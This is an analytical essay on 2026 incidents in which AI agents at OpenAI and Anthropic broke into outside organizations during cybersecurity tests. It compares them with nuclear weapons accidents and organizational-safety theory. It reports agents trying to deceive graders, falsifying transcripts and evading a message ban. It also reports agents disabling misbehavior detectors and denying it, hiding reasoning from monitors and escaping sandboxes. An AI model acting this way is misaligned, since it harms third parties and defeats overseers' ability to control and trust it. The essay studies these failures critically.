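OpenAI could have found more evidence in its training records. When it reviewed them after the break-in, it found that agents had cheated on tasks and probed off-limits systems more often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. The more serious kinds of unauthorized messages had also become more common. Before July, OpenAI monitored agents' written reasoning, but it concentrated on its own employees' coding work and paid less attention to research runs.

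Agents had a reason to cheat on the test, because some of its tasks may have no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task.

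OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Axios' account is closer to the record, since the responders in June could see what the agents were doing without hindsight.

The company also claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, although OpenAI made the claim already knowing what to look for. But an alert did reach staff in June, two weeks before the break-in, and nobody stopped the test. OpenAI later adopted a rule that teams should pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes. That rule addresses the failure to stop the test more directly than better monitoring does.

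### How OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, which agents were by then also attacking. At first nothing linked this activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled two during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identified this as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. The name of an OpenAI server had also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

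OpenAI learned of the break-in nine days after it began, and partly by luck. The alert came from the agents' attack on OpenAI itself, and the company says that attack played no part in the one on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack from the server's name, but OpenAI would then have relied on Hugging Face to tell it what its agents had done.

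OpenAI took longer to find every copy of the model. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and by 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. On 29 July they found another version from the same family still running and shut it down too.

OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement on 21 July, one day after establishing the connection. In the title, it described the two companies as partners addressing a "security incident during model evaluation". Three days later Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for the company to disclose more. OpenAI updated its statement, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and published the technical report three weeks after that. Platformer pointed out that nothing had required OpenAI to disclose so much detail.

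This disclosure was fast and fairly full for a company describing its own failure, but the most embarrassing facts came out last. The public learned on 21 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and only on 26 August that staff had watched related behavior in June and let it continue.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices and published their findings on the same day OpenAI published its own. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some noted in their reasoning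 that the attack was outside their assigned task but took part anyway.

Hugging Face did not think the agents had set out to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The accounts differ more over what the agents were looking for. OpenAI stressed that the agents were looking online for the answers to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program.

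OpenAI's summary supports METR on this point. According to the summary, most agents already had the correct answer but kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would stop an agent that is looking for them but would do little about one that is trying to deceive the grader.

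The accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the records were reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may have been referring to different records. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

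METR was open about the limits of its work:

- OpenAI set the terms. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own systems, its own investigation and the fixes it planned.
- OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.
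- The data left out a small fraction of the agents' messages and activity, and the researchers had to hand much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that they called often unreliable.
- The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and said this had influenced their judgment while drafting. They stood by their conclusions.

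METR took no payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later. In OpenAI's favor, it twice invited the researchers back after planning a visit of only two days, the second time to give them fuller data after they complained about gaps.

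There is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but little of what people at OpenAI did in the six weeks before. The public has only OpenAI's account of why nothing came of the late May observation and why the staff on call let the test continue in June. The company says it is still reviewing how it handled those weeks.

METR has since called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace misbehavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

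### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and halted the tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organizations, the earliest in April. It notified the affected organizations on 27 July, although it could reach only two of the three at first, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. No one had noticed anything before the search, whether at Anthropic, at Irregular, which ran the tests, or at the two organizations Anthropic had reached.

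In the tests, each model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left internet access open. In the case that Anthropic considered most serious at the time, a model broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed and ran within about an hour.

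Occasional spot checks would probably have missed these cases. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which an agent had broken into outside systems. Someone reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular reports that such incidents were similarly rare in its advanced simulations, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000, and that they usually happened late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Monitoring the runs as they happened would have been more likely to catch them, and Anthropic acknowledged that neither company had done enough of it.

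In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. It drew some optimism from the most recent of the three models, which had stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic corrected much of this account:

| Subject | What Anthropic reported in July | What it reported later |
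|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three, the earliest in April | Four, the earliest in January |
| Why the models attacked | They believed the real systems were part of a simulation | Their reasoning was biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it |
| Type of failure | Mostly operational | Misalignment as well, in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness |
| The model that stopped | Grounds for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, since it went on attacking in most reruns |
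| Damage to the company with the matching name | A model took credentials and got into a database | The model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |

Every correction makes the incidents look worse than the July post did. Anthropic explained that it had wanted to disclose them quickly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model had written. The early post was still worth publishing because it encouraged other developers to search their own records. But it was also the version most people read when the story was new. A company under that much pressure has reason to prefer the milder of two explanations, whether or not anyone there notices.

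Anthropic had left its first search largely to an AI agent, which missed a whole set of transcripts. Staff found the fourth case in August while collecting records to share with METR. The outside investigation was useful before METR's researchers had examined anything, because it made Anthropic look again.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. The review found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the search could recognize the kinds of case Anthropic already knew about, but a different test exposed a weakness in using one model to judge another. Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it missed the case of the harmful software package because it accepted the model's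 repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. It can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. On 5 November, METR published a long report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted that the inquiry into the hacking incidents is separate.

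### Did one fault link the companies?

Irregular tests models for several competing developers. In August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all broken into outside organizations during Irregular's tests. The developers blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular replied that no model had escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated, and that it had no open issues left. Both accounts can be true, because a model can reach outside organizations without escaping if its test environment has been left connected to the internet.

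The two primary accounts conflict on whether there was a single fault. Irregular says that all the disclosures after 30 July concern the same underlying issue Anthropic reported that day, and that it came from one test scenario. The firm's engineers had invented a company name for the scenario without realizing that it matched a real website. Models from several customers then attacked that website, because the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic reported that its three incidents involved three different scenarios, and described a matching name in only one of them.

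Anthropic's version is more convincing for its own cases, because a badly chosen name cannot explain why one model published a harmful software package or why another scanned about 9,000 other targets when it could not reach its intended one. Irregular may be right that the cases at other developers came from the scenario with the matching name. But it also admits that most of the problems it found concerned control over internet access, which is a broader problem than one badly chosen name. Each firm has an interest in its own version. Irregular's customers would worry less about one mistake that it has already fixed, while Anthropic looks better if much of the blame falls on a supplier. Anthropic did write, however, that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

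The evidence therefore suggests that several tests built by one firm had the same weakness, an internet connection that should have been closed or better controlled. The developers are competitors with separate safety teams, but they relied on the same supplier, so its mistake affected several of them as a common-cause failure.

The Hugging Face break-in does not belong in this group, because OpenAI ran that test itself and its agents got past existing controls, whereas Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI later described its own case involving Irregular as separate, along with one involving the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to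 ComplexDiscovery, but found no resulting harm and no escape from the sandbox.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had removed the safeguards that protect the public from their released models, and relied on the test environment to contain the models. Both later said that those safeguards would have caught or blocked most of the behavior. Neither company had anyone watching closely enough to notice when the environment failed to contain the models.

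### What employees fear about unreleased models

Incidents continued after the companies tightened their controls. In October, NDTV carried a report that two OpenAI agents doing internal coding work had disabled or weakened tools for detecting misbehavior, and that one of them then denied it to a programmer. OpenAI disclosed the cases and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Both had happened that month, so the company found them quickly.

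*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources described debates about whether to keep future models inside the companies and whether to train new ones at all. They said that the most advanced models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

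The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed people. Readers cannot tell how many work at each company or how many have used the models, and some who described the debate over training do not work at either company. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The headline described the models as too powerful ever to release, which goes further than the article, where some insiders think the problem can be solved.

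Some on-the-record evidence supports this view. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. Anthropic's own test results are more mixed. In a simulation of the conditions that led to the harmful software package, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is still a high rate, but the results count against the idea that each new model is harder to control than the last. Anthropic did not report results for the unreleased models that worry the employees most, so the tests cannot settle the argument about those models.

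In response to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even when this cost it money, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the responses she quoted, neither company denied that the debates were taking place.

Some of Mills's sources would prefer to keep the most capable models inside the companies and let outsiders use them only through products for particular fields. Anthropic's spokesperson objected, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in supports that objection, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

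## How far the comparison between arsenals and AI developers holds

The history of nuclear arsenals is a useful guide to the danger from AI if that danger arises mainly inside the companies that train the most capable models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it arises mainly as millions of people put AI to use, which would make the history of electricity or nuclear power a better guide. They revised part of their argument after the incidents of 2026.

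### The argument from few custodians

The case for the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A few organizations hold the hazard.
2. The hazard can cause harm before many people use it, or without anyone outside those organizations using it at all.
3. Such organizations drift into unsafe habits and learn slowly from their mistakes, even when their staff are competent.
4. So a large part of the risk depends on how safely those few organizations work, however widely the technology spreads.

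For nuclear weapons, the first two premises are hard to dispute. Nine states have all the weapons, and none of the 32 accidents on the American list involved a weapon being used against an enemy. The third premise rests on Sagan's archival research and the investigations of the Minot incident. A believer in high reliability theory could accept that organizations drift and still think that good leaders can stop the drift.

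The first premise is weaker for AI. A state can't make a warhead without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling. Any given level of capability may therefore stay in the hands of a few developers for only a limited time. The argument applies best to the newest models, whose behavior is also the least familiar to their developers.

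The Hugging Face break-in supports the second premise directly, because it happened during an internal test. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. "Conceived" is a little strong, because the test had asked the agents to break into software, though not into Hugging Face.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion covers only harm that starts inside AI developers. Safer tests would do little to prevent a criminal from misusing a released model.

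### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet. They explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organizations have to rearrange their work before they benefit much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes could do serious harm. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. On this view, regulators and users usually have time to find faults before a technology is in wide use.

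Their original view of accidents was fairly optimistic. Developers and the organizations that use AI should have the main responsibility for preventing accidents, market forces will often give them enough reason to do so, and regulation should fill the gaps. They allowed for three exceptions:

- Competition might be so intense that companies neglect safety.
- A company might be so large and powerful that it could do catastrophic damage before its poor safety put it out of business.
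- An agent might escape from an obscure user's control and copy itself. They classed this as misalignment, and called catastrophic misalignment speculative.

The second exception is close to the argument from few custodians, but its proponents conclude that control of AI should be spread more widely, because when many products depend on one model, a weakness in that model affects them all. This is an economy-wide common-cause failure, and their remedy is the opposite of the one most governments chose for nuclear weapons.

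They also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, except for military AI, which they left out of their analysis. For accidents with otherwise harmless applications, they wrote, "the right analogy is nuclear power". Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The damage from a reactor accident falls mostly on the country that built the reactor, and a public backlash driven by fear of such accidents held the industry back.

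The Hugging Face break-in fits this analogy poorly. The agents were not running an application that anyone had adopted, and they damaged another company. The essay had described risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", which directly denies the second premise. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that a system that takes commands too literally would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI's agents did misbehave in a test, as that argument predicts, but the test itself caused the harm.

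Kapoor and Narayanan conceded much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now want laws that make companies liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. That is close to accepting the conclusion of the argument from few custodians, at least for this kind of harm.

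Kapoor and Narayanan still think the main thesis has held up. The agents' misbehavior became public while it was far from causing serious harm, and the agents were bad at hiding their traces. They take this as support for their expectation that AI's dangers will grow gradually and give people time to respond. It is some support, but it comes only from the incidents that people found. Nobody noticed the earliest of Anthropic's incidents for about seven months, even though the agents involved were not trying to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether the public reaction will change what companies do.

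The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that outside controls can limit the danger without alignment. The argument based on the small number of custodians does not depend on who is right about the speed of adoption, because a company can lose control of an agent in a test however quickly customers later adopt the finished product.

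### Five accidents side by side

| | Safeguard that failed | Who noticed, and after how long | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | The locked bomb rack and the safing pins | Everyone saw the crash. Investigators worked out within weeks how far one bomb had got | In January 1960 officials approved a safer switch, which technicians had not yet fitted |
| Damascus, 1980 | The rubber flap around the missile, and the rule about which wrench to use | The airmen and the alarms, at once | Years of leaks, and a private appeal from worried airmen to civilian officials |
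| Minot, 2007 | Four checks of the missiles | A crew at the receiving base, after more than 36 hours | Official advisers in 1995, 1998 and 2006, and a meeting at Minot that spring |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | The isolation of OpenAI's tests from the internet | Hugging Face, within days. OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible after nine days | Staff traced an alert to the same test two weeks earlier and let it continue |
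| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | The assumption that the tests had no internet access | Anthropic, when it searched its records, after up to about seven months | None known |

The length of OpenAI's delay depends on when the break-in began. OpenAI dates it to 11–13 July, but Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates it to 9 July. According to Dubach, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions dated 9 to 13 July, so the agents had evidently begun before the 11th. Counted from the 9th, the delay was eleven days.

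People immediately noticed the accidents that made a noise but took much longer to notice the silent ones. A live warhead looked like a dummy from outside, and an agent breaking into a real company looked much like an agent doing its exercise. In both the Minot and Hugging Face incidents, the people on the receiving end noticed first. People responsible for systems that can fail without obvious signs therefore need to check for failures deliberately, which crews at Minot had stopped doing and Anthropic had hardly started.

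The warnings are weaker evidence than they appear. The Stack's *As a viral post claims OpenAI fostered a secret AI civilization* reported that an OpenAI team had seen agents' "disallowed internet access" a month before the attack and taken no decisive action. A reporter could write something similar after almost any accident, because large organizations have unresolved warnings on file. Suppose a search of the files would find a warning before 95 per cent of accidents, but also in 80 per cent of comparable periods without an accident. Finding a warning would then multiply the odds of an accident by only 95/80, or about 1.2.

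In April and June 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, ran exercises about losing control of AI at a frontier developer. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do, as it recalled in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. That conclusion was correct but did not identify a particular test to stop. The alert of 27 June 2026 did, so the decision to carry on after it is better evidence of a weakness inside the company than any failure to act on the earlier warning.

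Five famous cases can't show how often such organizations fail, or whether AI developers fail more often than the Air Force did. The table lists no earlier warning for Anthropic, possibly because nobody was watching closely enough to give one.

### What accident researchers say about AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Diane Vaughan's theory to frontier AI developers. They argue that a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift toward disaster, through four mechanisms:

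- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who urge caution have to prove that something is dangerous.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, through nothing worse than the division of labor and the chain of reporting.
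- Independent oversight erodes as regulators grow close to the industry they regulate.

Their cases are the *Challenger* launch, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The Boeing crashes began with software that relied on a single sensor, and Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis for the regulator. None of the cases is a nuclear arsenal, and all ended in a major accident. The arsenals are useful for comparison because Strategic Air Command and its successors went through similar drift for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. These mechanisms evidently do not lead to the worst outcome on any particular schedule.

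The events of 2026 support the four mechanisms unevenly. The evidence is best for structural secrecy, since OpenAI's leaders handled the server failure in July without knowing what the responders in June had learned. It is weakest for the erosion of oversight, because AI developers never had a strong independent regulator. Barkett and colleagues make a stronger point when they object that the developers define, run and enforce their own safety tests. The idea of deviance also fits Minot better than OpenAI, because Minot's crews stopped following a written checklist, whereas AI developers are still deciding what the checklist should be.

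The paper acknowledges that "consistency is not proof". The departures of safety researchers and the changes to companies' safety policies fit its theory that companies are drifting, but would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. The paper proposes testing this by looking at what prompts policy changes. If companies are learning, their policies should change after new safety information, and if they are drifting, the policies should loosen after moves by competitors. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause anything they cannot clear within 30 minutes is one change that followed new safety information. Telling the two explanations apart would take a long series of such changes.

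Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from engineering in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that a system can score well on AUC, a measure of how accurately a model classifies things, and still be dangerous because of the people, incentives and procedures around it. They say that people often treat disasters such as Chernobyl and *Challenger* as freak accidents, although the hazards were well known beforehand and nobody acted on them. Like the warnings in the table, this is evidence from hindsight and has the same weakness. They also criticize organizations that multiply small failure probabilities together and then ignore the product, a criticism that would also have applied to the Joint Chiefs in 1958.

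Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from AI and think it draws attention away from risks in real systems, while Barkett and colleagues worry about a failure from which nobody could recover. Both groups nevertheless want people with real authority over safety inside the companies. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues raised the general idea before either paper, when they listed organizational risks in 2023 among the main sources of a possible AI catastrophe.

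The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses Perrow's theory to reach a more optimistic conclusion. Perrow thought that society should redesign or give up technologies with catastrophic accidents. The foundation replies that society may decide an accident costs less than a redesign, and that accidents teach people how to prevent worse ones. Its example is the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student in 1988. The worm disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet, and five weeks later officials announced the first national team for responding to such emergencies.

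That team started with four part-time workers, and by the foundation's own account it took more than 15 years to build a network of similar teams. Nuclear reform was no faster, since the Pentagon took 18 years after Goldsboro to agree, even in principle, to deal with its worst weapons. An organization that expects to learn from accidents has to survive the years between an accident and the fix. OpenAI had admitted responsibility on 21 July, so the foundation is also wrong that the truth about Hugging Face came out weeks later at a conference.

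### Commanders and competitors

Unlike an air force, which answers to a government, an AI company answers to customers and investors. Barkett and colleagues think commercial competition, together with rivalry between the United States and China, puts more pressure on AI developers than almost any industry has faced outside wartime. Strategic Air Command also had a rival, and it kept armed bombers in the air because it feared a surprise attack. The larger difference is that someone had authority over the whole military. Robert Gates could dismiss the heads of the Air Force, and the Air Force could stop every ferry flight at once. An AI company that stops its tests on its own may fall behind its competitors.

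Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the market can reward safety. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and became the most successful. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But this depended on two conditions that don't hold for a break-in during a private test: a regulator could revoke a license, and people could see crashes and trace them to a company.

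Customers may not punish a developer for a model's escape if it makes the model look powerful, and the escape may even help sales. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argued that OpenAI's account of the breach had turned it into "a product demo", although the article did not accuse the company of staging it. On balance, commercial competition makes it harder for AI developers to be safe than it was for the military.

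### A bomb stays put, but an agent keeps trying

A bomb doesn't try to defeat its safeguards or adapt when a faulty switch is repaired. At Goldsboro, the crash pulled out the pins, and the steps that followed were purely physical. OpenAI's agents, however, responded to the safeguards themselves. According to Fortune, OpenAI took away their ability to post messages in early July, so they began creating directories and using the directory names as messages.

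This changes the arithmetic of safeguards. Suppose that a barrier has a weakness that an agent finds in one run out of 1,000. A single run would almost certainly leave the barrier intact. If about 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, as many as took part on OpenAI's main message board, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (999/1,000)^1,200 ≈ 0.70.

The agents also shared what they learned, so one success could open the way for the rest.

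Software is also harder to keep track of than bombs, because someone can copy a model and leave the original in place, whereas a stolen bomb would be missing from its bunker. OpenAI found another version of its research model running six days after its staff had reported shutting down every version.

An AI agent is harder to hold safely than a bomb because it can act, but it is easier to study. Developers can repeat a test thousands of times and record every step, which weapon engineers could never do. About 3,000 runs without a harmful action would support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of harmful actions is below one in 1,000. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test, and models sometimes behave differently when they treat a situation as a simulation. Even so, it is better evidence than the Air Force ever had from its accident count.

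### A danger that people dispute

People disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was even a warning, whereas no one in the Air Force doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times (*'Primarily a PR story'*) that OpenAI calls its technology dangerous to convey that it is powerful and worth investing in. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the idea that the break-in was a marketing stunt ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, had not noticed for several days and had ended up dealing with law enforcement.

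Thickstun may be right about OpenAI's choice of words in July, but the August report makes it hard to believe that the whole affair was publicity. Few companies would advertise that their staff had seen the agents misbehaving and let the test continue. Thickstun also said that models are getting good at finding security weaknesses, so he doubted OpenAI's story more than the models' capability.

The deeper dispute is about catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. More measurements settled whether it would. They do not consider nuclear war speculative in this sense. By their definition, though, the risk of an accidental detonation was partly speculative for many weapons. Engineers disagreed about whether a given bomb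 could explode in a fire, and some of them could find out only by burning and crushing its parts. If a risk is speculative, that is a reason to research it soon, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund more research on AI's risks.

Disagreement about the hazard makes safety harder to achieve at AI developers than in nuclear arsenals, because people who doubt a danger will not accept much delay or expense to prevent it. But agreement would not be enough to ensure safety, since the officials who ordered more studies in the 1970s knew exactly what the weapons could do.

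### Secrecy and disclosure

AI developers have so far told the public much more, and much sooner, than the nuclear custodians did. OpenAI admitted responsibility eight days after the break-in ended, while the public waited 52 years to read an official engineer's judgment that one switch had prevented a disaster at Goldsboro. Outside investigators have also been able to correct the first accounts. After METR published its findings, Platformer acknowledged that it had misunderstood why the agents attacked.

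But the companies choose what to disclose. Forlini noted on 24 July that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had yet given the exact date of the attack. Schlosser got the Goldsboro memo through the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover a private company's files. So AI developers compare well on disclosure today, but someone who investigates one of their accidents in 2076 may have less to work with than Schlosser had.

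### Little experience and no known limit on the harm

Barkett and colleagues call the frontier developers "adolescent institutions", none much more than a decade old. Their youth is a real disadvantage compared with the Air Force of 2007. It is a smaller one compared with the United States of 1958, which had had nuclear weapons for 13 years and was putting a new kind of bomb on a new kind of patrol. The Air Force's long experience did not prevent the 2007 failure at Minot, because the people who had that experience had retired or moved to other work.

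The pace of change is a more serious handicap. Sandia's engineers could study the same four urgent weapons for ten years, which was far too slow, but their findings still applied. AI developers replace their models within months, so a lesson about how one model behaves may be out of date by the time staff learn it. Lessons about passwords, network connections and who can stop a test will last longer.

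The possible harm from an AI accident is also less certain than the harm from a nuclear one. Wellerstein could estimate how much land the Goldsboro bomb would have contaminated. That estimate is a reasonable limit on the harm from one bomb, provided nobody mistakes the explosion for an attack, as officials might have done at Thule. Nobody can make a similar estimate for a future AI system. AI accidents have done little harm so far, so developers can learn from them with less damage than Strategic Air Command could ever have counted on.

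Uncertainty about how much harm an escaped AI agent would do makes it harder for a developer to decide how safe is safe enough. Walske could limit the chance of a detonation to one in a million because he knew roughly what a detonation would do. A one in 1,000 chance of an escape might be tolerable if the agent steals some passwords but intolerable if it does much worse, and people who disagree about the harm will not agree on an acceptable probability.

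### Can a research company work like an aircraft carrier?

High-reliability theorists studied crews who repeated familiar work with nearly full knowledge of their equipment. AI researchers are investigating what nobody yet knows, and they expect most of their experiments to go wrong in some way. Procedures that suit a flight deck could slow research without making it safer, because nobody can write a drill for behavior that no model has shown yet. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that progress requires mistakes, and it fears laws that forbid whole kinds of experiment.

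Kroll and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat AI as so new that people must reinvent safety from scratch. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their AI as Normal Technology essay that known control methods and ordinary organizational standards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Finding out whether an agent can exploit an unknown weakness takes research, but checking whether the test has an internet connection and deciding who can stop it do not.

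Research also has an advantage in Perrow's terms, because he classed research firms as loosely coupled organizations. A company that stops a test loses some days of work, while a bomber crew in a disintegrating aircraft or a missile crew with a leaking fuel tank could not stop what was happening. OpenAI had two weeks between its June alert and the break-in. This time to respond can disappear once a test is running, since the agents on the main message board exchanged more than 11,000 messages and files a day.

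Those replies cover the precautions people already know how to take. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, and OpenAI's agents quickly got around the fixes it made in July. Containing the most capable models is also partly a research problem, whereas aircraft carrier crews never had to solve research problems while landing aircraft.

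## Arsenal safeguards that AI developers have and lack

By late 2026 the leading AI developers had adopted versions of several safeguards that nuclear custodians built up over decades. They had staff whose job was to object, limits set in advance, outside inspectors and some rules for reporting mishaps. They had made the least progress on equipment that stays safe when people make mistakes.

### Who can stop a training run

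Sandia set up a nuclear safety department in 1968, but its engineers could only advise. Officials and commanders had the power to stop operations, and they used it to withdraw unmodified bombs after Goldsboro and to suspend ferry flights after Minot.

AI companies have also stopped work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and shifted resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. On 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned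 October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests in July and wrote at the end of August that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

So executives will stop work even when stopping hurts them, but they also decide when to restart it. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October. It wrote that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our ...". That is a low standard, because the agents in July had escaped by persistence. No outsider had to approve the restart, which OpenAI announced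 three weeks later.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, partly separates the people who build AI from those who check it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes an internal team that checks whether a company's controls work, and an independent board committee that receives reports and sees that faults get fixed. The power to check controls and have faults fixed is weaker than the power to stop work, and a committee that meets every few weeks could not have intervened in a break-in that took days.

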